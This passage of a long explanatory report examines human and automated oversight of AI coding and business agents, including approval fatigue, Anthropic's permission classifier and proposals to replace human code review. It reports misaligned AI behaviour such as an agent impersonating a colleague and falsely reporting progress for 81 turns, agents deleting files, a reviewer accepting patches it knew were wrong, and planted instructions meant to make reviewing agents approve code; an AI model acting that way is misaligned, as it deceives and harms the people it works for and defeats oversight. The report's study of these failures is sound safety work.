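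Restoring an agent does not reverse its effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would leave the account renamed. Retrying can make matters worse. In *UndoBench*, a test they cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated outside effects in 53% of trials.

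For actions in between, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests giving the user about 30 seconds to cancel. It also suggests that software could learn to stop asking about actions the user always approves. A record of approvals alone is a poor basis for this, because it does not show how much damage the next mistake would do.

A checkpoint first becomes useful when the agent reaches a choice that depends on something only the reviewer knows. The agent should ask then, before other work builds on that choice. Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests can come after the meaningful decision, and recommend asking people where their judgement can change the outcome. Agents often need such input. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

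An agent can raise some of these questions itself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent looks for ambiguities before carrying out a plan and asks the user about important unresolved choices. If the run has exceeded 10 tool calls or 5 minutes, the agent also reviews its results before reporting them. But the agent that copied 90 days from an old contract didn't notice there was a choice to ask about, so the company should schedule checks in advance for facts that often change, such as payment terms.

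### The rule applied to the supplier contract

| Step | Can the company reverse it? | Stakes | Does the manager have private knowledge? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the old contract and emails | Nothing to reverse | Low | No | No check |
| Settle the price, payment term and delivery dates | Yes, but later work depends on it | High | Yes, from phone calls | Milestone review near step 10 |
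| Draft the contract | Yes | Low | Little | No check |
| Change the price in the supplier database | Partly, since orders may already use it | Medium | Little | Hold until final sign-off |
| Send the contract | No | High | Perhaps a recent change | Final sign-off |

The manager makes two decisions instead of 33. At the milestone, they check a list of terms and sources. At sign-off, they check the exact file and recipient, the proposed database change and any term that differs from the approved list.

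Another option is to move the risky step instead of adding a checkpoint. If the agent prepares the new price as a draft entry, the software can hold it with the email, so the agent doesn't change the database before the manager's review.

### How much review do deployed systems need?

Many companies allow their agents little autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of agents in live or pilot use between July and October 2025. Of the 60 systems with data on step counts, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In interviews, developers also described agents that could only read data, including one that wrote bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, and agents have become more capable since.

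In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was only about 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

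*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much final review a company needs to reach a given level of reliability, which the number of steps between interventions does not show. It tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a chosen confidence level went to a person, and the rest were accepted automatically. The share of answers that goes to a person is called the escalation rate.

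If *e* is the escalation rate, *a* the accuracy of the automatically accepted answers and *h* the share of escalated cases that the reviewer resolves correctly, the combined reliability is:

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *h*

Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to escalate 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

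The target is modest, but each system had to meet it with 95% statistical confidence on cases not used to choose the confidence level. The estimated reliability was therefore higher than 76%, at about 86% for Sonnet 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. That is optimistic if reviewers are as fallible as in the experiments on silent defects, though a clinician who works through the record afresh may do better than someone who only inspects the agent's answer. At the same escalation rates, reviewers would have to be right in about 68% of cases for Sonnet 5 to meet the target, and in about 81% for GPT-5.4.

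As the reliability target rises, the share of cases that can skip human review quickly shrinks. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person. This is largely because reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time, so escalating more cases cannot raise reliability above 90%.

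## What happens to a reviewer who approves many requests?

Reviewers tend to look less closely as requests accumulate, and some stop reading the requests or turn them off. In one large experiment, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so approval fatigue is only part of the problem.

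### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

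Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. With this many testers, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead, and it stopped 937 of them (89%).

The human rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over longer sessions, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same person early and late. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the difference would reflect that habit rather than how long they had been working.

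The decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If every tester had performed at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. They had no files or customers to lose, and may reasonably have thought a deletion command harmless in a disposable test environment. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, though. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison because it was justifying a product change. A week later, it made the classifier the default for new sessions on three of its paid plans. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

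People can do much better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds each approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these, taking about eight seconds per action on average. One of these seven actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which some users might welcome, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68%.

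Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action and saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which were for unwanted actions. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Participants also had to recognise different things in the two studies, so comparing the results doesn't show how much each condition mattered.

### What approval rates show

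Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use of Claude Code. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The two figures may cover different users and types of prompt, so the increase is not good evidence that people have become less careful.

An approval rate, like an override rate, is by itself a poor measure of what share of dangerous commands people catch. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, catching all of them instead of 13.6% would lower the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To measure the catch rate, a company has to know which requests were dangerous, as the researchers did when they planted one.

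Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

The figures on bypassing permission prompts are easier to interpret. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used this mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for some shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

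Many of these standing permissions cover every command that starts a Python program. Anthropic considers this in practice the same as allowing any command, because such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

If a quarter of dangerous commands occur in sessions without prompts, and reviewers catch 13.6% of the rest, they catch about 10% overall (0.75 × 13.6%). This is only an illustration, because sessions without prompts may differ in risk. Some developers turn off the prompts only inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage the agent can do.

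### Months of code review

A permission prompt takes seconds to answer. Pull request reviewers have more time and can read the code, but their behaviour also seems to change with repetition.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's reviews, the share that approved the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. These percentages look low partly because a GitHub review can also request changes or just leave a comment.

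About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often in the later part, and 28% approved less often. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth.

Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so growing leniency towards all code does not explain the change. The agents' pull requests did not become smaller either. The number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval better than the date did.

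Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation explains the results better than justified trust. They argue that if reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more often but inspected the code as thoroughly as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how thoroughly reviewers inspect code. Reviewers often comment when they find a problem, so better code would lead to fewer comments and more approvals even if they read every line. All four agents in the study were updated during 2025, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

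The median time between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't show whether reviewers spent more or less time reviewing, because it includes the time the request spent waiting. A reviewer could open a request after 13 hours and approve it within a minute.

### Why people click through

The most obvious reason reviewers stop checking carefully is the volume of requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another said they could not possibly go through all the requests. A third, working under a three-hour deadline, stopped reading the code and only tested whether the result worked.

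The same study surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, because people may not notice or admit such a change.

Past success makes checking seem less worthwhile. In one of twelve interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their programming experiment, a participant described examining the AI's work at first, then letting it carry on after it had done well. This can be sensible if, for example, an agent has made no mistakes in 200 similar tasks, since its mistakes are probably rare and the reviewer has other uses for their time. But a reviewer who has stopped looking may not notice when the agent starts making mistakes. One interviewee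 became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

Some reviewers know that they are not checking. One interviewee called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others said they might not notice that they weren't checking when they were busy, which suggests that a reminder to pay attention would help some reviewers more than others.

Knowing about the dangers does not reliably make people careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and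 how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were also not much more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of its code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. However, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to do this for four types of action, including access to passwords and destructive commands. All of these figures are self-reported.

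Supervising agents can be tiring even when they save work overall. In the same survey, half of the developers said agents reduced their workload but also found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. The most demanding task was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

Other requests are hard to judge even when the reviewer is alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports belong to both groups.

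For example, a reviewer may see a prompt to approve the command "python3 setup.py". This looks like routine installation, but the command runs whatever code is in the file, which could delete a folder. Even a rested reviewer who reads every word of the prompt can't tell whether it will without opening the file, which takes much longer than clicking to approve.

Strict protections can also lead people to turn them off. One person in the reports wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, so they turned off a setting that prevented deletion. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

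These reports show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely post about an approval prompt that worked and large losses attract more attention than small ones. The agents' own mistakes contributed to the incidents in 168 reports, and failures or limits of the surrounding software contributed in 218, so in many cases the reviewer was only one of several causes.

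### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If attention runs out, a company that sends every action to a person may end up less safe than one that sends only some of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how. Suppose a reviewer has already handled *n* requests and has a capacity of *C*. The model gives the reviewer's reliability, the chance of stopping a dangerous request, as:

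*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every request until it reaches a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25:

- After 25 reviews, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 0, or 100%.
- After 45 reviews, it is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%.
- After 65 reviews, it is 1 − 0.02 × 40, or 20%, and it stays there.

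Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with a real software guard and 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The 83 actions that Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block count as dangerous. The guard used fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score. Actions at or above a chosen score went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the guard's misses but tires the reviewer sooner. Turan tried different cut-off scores to find the share of actions to send to the reviewer that would let the least danger through.

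| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, the best policy sends them 80 of the 125 actions and lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones (42%). Sending all 125 lets through about 47 (57%).

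A rough calculation shows where the 57% comes from. A reviewer who sees every request misses none of the dangerous actions among the first 25 requests, about 41% among the next 40, and 80% among the last 60. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread, the reviewer would miss about 52% of them overall. Turan's figure is slightly higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late.

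The best policy still sends the reviewer more than three times as many requests as they have capacity for, because even at 20% reliability, a reviewer stops some dangerous actions that would otherwise run. Sending everything to a person is therefore much safer in this model than having no review, which would let all 83 dangerous actions through.

The percentages in the table should not guide policy, because they come from a simulation without human reviewers. Turan chose the capacity, the rate of decline and the minimum rather than measuring them, and says that the result follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires. The actions were also unusually difficult, and two thirds of them were dangerous. The simulation has no rest breaks, and its reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

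Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has handled 45 requests and 20 more are coming. Reviewing one extra request lowers reliability by 0.02 for each of those 20. If *b* is the average chance that one of them is dangerous, the reviewer will miss an expected 20 × 0.02 × *b*, or 0.4*b*, more dangerous actions. If the extra action has a chance *p* of being dangerous, the reviewer, whose reliability is now 0.6, stops an expected 0.6*p* by reviewing it. The extra review is worthwhile only if *p* is more than two thirds of *b*, which would rule out a routine request to list files but not a request to delete a database.

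Microsoft has proposed a similar policy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In a response to a US government consultation, the company argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. This saves reviewers' attention but relies on software to recognise those actions. How well software does that, and whether it adds to human review, are separate questions.

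People who get fewer requests do not necessarily review them more closely. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. They had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted.

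The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules. Eighteen requests may also be too few to exhaust anyone, so the result does not contradict the capacity model. But it suggests that how people understand a request matters as well as how many they have seen. Someone who has chosen "ask" may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, although Yan did not test this explanation.

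### Losing the skill to review

A tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild, and the reviewer may not notice the loss.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in when it fails. The system takes over the routine work that kept people in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases.

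Suppose a purchasing manager has drafted contracts for ten years and knows which delivery clauses lead to disputes. An agent then takes over the renewals, and the manager only approves finished drafts. Two years later, a supplier proposes an unusual clause, and the agent misjudges it. The company now depends on the experience of a manager who has not drafted a clause since the agent took over. A successor who has only approved drafts may never have gained that experience.

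Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening with AI, but only some of their evidence bears closely on reviewers. A 2025 observational study at several medical centres, which is among the most relevant, suggested that doctors who become used to AI assistance in colonoscopy may lose skill. Finding abnormalities in an image resembles finding errors in an agent's work. But because the study was observational, something else that changed at the same time could explain the result, and doctors who search for abnormalities with AI are doing a different job from people who approve an agent's finished work.

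They also cite early evidence from brain recordings, which showed reduced connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model. The recordings measured brain activity only during the task, so they do not establish that people become worse at judging essays, let alone at finding errors in code or contracts.

Other evidence comes from self-reports. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated all their code. Such reports are worth taking seriously, but nobody tested whether that person's skills had declined.

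Mitchell and colleagues' central claim, that the act of overseeing AI damages the ability to oversee it, goes further than these findings. It is a reasonable hypothesis, and their paper is explicitly a position paper. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and regularly measure how many known errors they find. They would also need a comparison group that kept doing the underlying work, because reviewers might also find fewer errors if the agent's errors became harder to find over the same period.

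Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt to agents quickly enough, because agents keep changing. They also distinguish agents from search engines, which people did learn how far to trust. A search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, they argue, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work unfolds.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers adapt. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent more often than new users did, and participants in the silent-defect experiment found more errors after they had seen their own results. But learning how an agent tends to fail is different from staying good at the work itself. The purchasing manager might get quicker at noticing when the agent has copied old payment terms and still lose the ability to recognise a bad delivery clause. Adapting probably also depends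 on feedback, because a manager who never learns which approvals were mistakes has little basis for changing how they review.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak review could make later review harder. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired reviewers approve work because it has a confident, readable summary, training on those approvals could teach agents to produce such summaries whether or not the work is sound. Later reviewers would then find errors harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. A developer could weaken it by checking a sample of the approvals before training on them.

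## Does an automated check do better than a person, and do the two add up?

An automated check can stop far more dangerous commands than a person clicking through prompts, and adding that person to the check may help very little. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared each tester's decision with that of its classifier on the same command. Some of the counts below were calculated by subtraction.

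| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the people could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the people would have stopped six more.

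### Why the second check added so little

The main reason is that the testers caught few dangerous commands of any kind. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it missed, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%.

People caught 5.2% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it stopped, perhaps because some of the missed commands would look harmless to anyone.

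In general, if the first check catches a share *c* of dangerous proposals and the second catches a share *h* of those that the first missed, together they catch:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

This formula does not include the second check's overall catch rate. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous commands adds nothing if the classifier already catches the same ones. A careful expert who caught half of the classifier's misses would raise the total catch rate from 89% to 94.5%. The experiment does not rule this out, because it tested people working quickly through routine prompts.

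A second check also adds false rejections. If each check independently rejects 10% of sound proposals and either can block, together they reject 19%.

A classifier may help more by reducing the number of requests a person sees. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If these rates held and one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would flag about 48 of every 10,000 actions, about eight of them dangerous. A person could give each request much more attention when reviewing 48 than when reviewing 10,000. However, Yan's participants did not become more careful when they had fewer prompts, so this benefit needs testing.

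When a person can overrule the classifier, a flagged command stays blocked only if they reject it too. At the testers' rates, 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would have stayed blocked. People would presumably look more closely at a command they knew the classifier had flagged, but the experiment did not test this.

### How the classifier decides

In the version Anthropic first described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes what the tools return, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. Actions that only read data, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without the classifier.

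The classifier checks the remaining actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. In the second, the classifier reasons at more length about the actions flagged in the first. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised missed oversteps from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant.

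When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking a person for approval.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that this is better than constant prompts but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests. If the helper steals data, the command that starts it may still look normal.

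### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

These are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each method had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them seriously harmful. If the safety system flagged 317 of the manual sessions and 833 of the others, including all 20 harmful ones in each group, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two methods were equally safe.

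The classifier was also optional at the time, so the users who turned it on may have had different projects or habits from those who didn't. All the sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and Anthropic does not give the number of sessions. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it is weak evidence that the classifier caused the difference.

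### The case for ending mandatory code review

Monperrus (2026) goes further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that AI agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of most code changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, regulated code, and cases where the reviewing agents are uncertain. This is a position paper and presents no new data.

His first premise is that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply. They can look for defects, enforce a consistent style, explain changes to the team and keep documentation current. As evidence, he cites SWE-bench, where the share of software problems agents solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But solving a reported problem is a different task from finding an unreported one.

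The second premise is that people provide little assurance when they review an agent's code, because the code looks plausible and checking it carefully takes too much effort. The experiments on silent defects support much of this, since participants missed about half of the errors or more. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said problems were hard to spot in plausible-looking code. Still, a reviewer who catches half of the errors provides more than the "illusory" assurance Monperrus describes.

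Third, Monperrus argues that human review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Some of these reviews may have been cursory. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the code.

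The last premise concerns cost. Monperrus says developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review and often wait more than a day for comments on their own code. As AI reviewers find more defects, people have fewer left to find, but their time costs as much as before. He believes human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth. Whether he is right depends on *h*, the share of the AI reviewer's misses that people catch, and he has no measurement of it.

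### How many defects do AI reviewers find?

The 2026 benchmarks give very different answers, partly because they start from different sets of defects.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect into an established project. The best systems found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were could badly overestimate how many defects it catches.

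These defects all stayed in the projects until someone reported them, so any human review at the time had missed them. An AI reviewer that finds a third of them would therefore add to human review. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide which code to merge. A low catch rate is a good reason not to use an AI reviewer as the only gate, but the reviewer could still be one gate among several, as automated tests are. The study's strongest model was GPT-5.2, so newer reviewers may do better.

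*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite selection. It includes only problems that human reviewers had raised, so it cannot show what AI reviewers find and people miss. The benchmark turned these problems into automated tests. A coding agent then revised the code using the AI reviewer's comments, and the review counted as successful if the revised code passed. Together, the AI reviewers solved about 40% of the tasks.

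The test was also strict. In one case, a human reviewer objected that a text field was too short and asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it, which counted as a failure.

AI reviewers can do much better on planted defects. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compared eight models as reviewers of scientific code. The models caught 31 to 46 of 47 defects and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. If 5% of changes were faulty, only about one in twelve of the changes that model rejected would be faulty. This may be acceptable if another agent handles the rejections, but checking them would quickly use up a person's time.

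An AI reviewer can find a defect and still accept the patch. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had identified the defect. It may have treated the missing behaviour as not required by the task. A company that uses an AI reviewer as a gate therefore needs to measure the reviewer's decisions as well as its comments.

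Developers often ignore AI reviewers' suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Some of the ignored suggestions may have been right. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a later study of 1.02 million pull requests by the same group, found that some ways of using AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review. The study judged quality by warning signs in the process, such as very large changes, and did not count defects. Projects also used AI agents more often on large changes, which could explain some of the result.

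None of these studies had people and AI reviewers examine the same changes under equal conditions, so they do not settle which is better.

### Objections to Monperrus, and his replies

#### Shared blind spots

If one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, they may make the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a reviewer without an external specification can compare the code only with itself. In the refund task described earlier, the code that ignored refunds was internally consistent, so the error appears only when someone compares the code with the requirement to subtract refunds.

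Monperrus acknowledges the problem and proposes several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, that must all agree. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested part of this idea with 150 planted errors in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by a different model raised the share found to 56.7%.

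The improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer, because two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair. Findings from different models still overlapped by 37% to 46%, compared with 52% for reviews from the same model. Requiring all the models to agree also increases false rejections.

#### Intent

Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts from his own use of agents that they inspect code better than people do. He argues that an agent can check code against a specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what the company wants. Monperrus treats such decisions as exceptions, while Crosley sees them in every change that matters.

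*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence for Crosley's view. People reviewing coding agents' context files had raised concerns such as whether a rule was necessary or out of date. Three AI reviewers recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,962 such concerns, even though they had access to the whole project.

Yang and colleagues had turned off web access, so the AI reviewers could not check some facts. The benchmark again contained only concerns that people had raised. People also often raised none, and about 72% of the changes to context files received no substantive review.

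Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. This exception is sensible but hard to apply. If a supplier agreed to 30 days by phone, nothing in the agent's input shows that this information is missing, so nothing prompts the agent to request human review.

#### Architecture

A reviewer who knows the whole system may see that a change duplicates existing code or will make later work harder. Monperrus replies that ordinary code review seldom does this well, and that teams should use design documents and separate architecture reviews. *More Code, Less Reuse* finds that reviewers may overlook duplicated code, which fits his reply. But his reply supports moving human review to where it works better, and a team that ends code review before setting up the other reviews will miss the problems its reviewers did catch.

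Vaughan (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review?* that AI reviewers miss architectural decisions that people notice, and cites the 40% result from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* against a simple reading of Monperrus. That result shows that AI reviewers do not yet find everything people find. Monperrus could accept this and still argue that the problems they miss do not justify mandatory review.

#### Accountability

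Automated approval leaves no person to answer for the harm a change causes. An agent may also miss that a change breaks users' reasonable expectations of privacy. Monperrus replies that teams should deal with ethical questions when they set requirements and when they monitor the finished product. He would keep a named person for regulated code. For other code, someone still has to answer for the decision to let agents approve it, even if nobody reads each change.

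Monperrus also concedes that a contributor could hide instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and he knows of no complete defence. Using several agents helps less if the same hidden text misleads all of them.

### What experiments on people and AI together found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, before coding agents became common. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

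When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

In one study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI's advice reached only 69%. In the same study, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

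In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision and could replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. If a checkpoint instead makes the classifier's blocks final, adding a person cannot reduce the number of dangerous actions stopped, but it can increase the number of sound actions rejected.

Later work mostly supports the main finding and suggests when combinations do better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of its 74 studies told participants whether their answers had been right. Combinations did somewhat better in those studies, especially when the AI also explained its answers. This evidence is tentative because no study directly compared giving feedback with withholding it, but it fits the experiment on silent defects, where participants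 improved after seeing their results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. This favours having software check what it can check well and having people decide the questions that depend on what they alone know, but the studies do not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

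*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked interactively with an AI gained 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, the combination gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. A reviewer who sees only a finished proposal is closer to the second situation.

### When the check is exact

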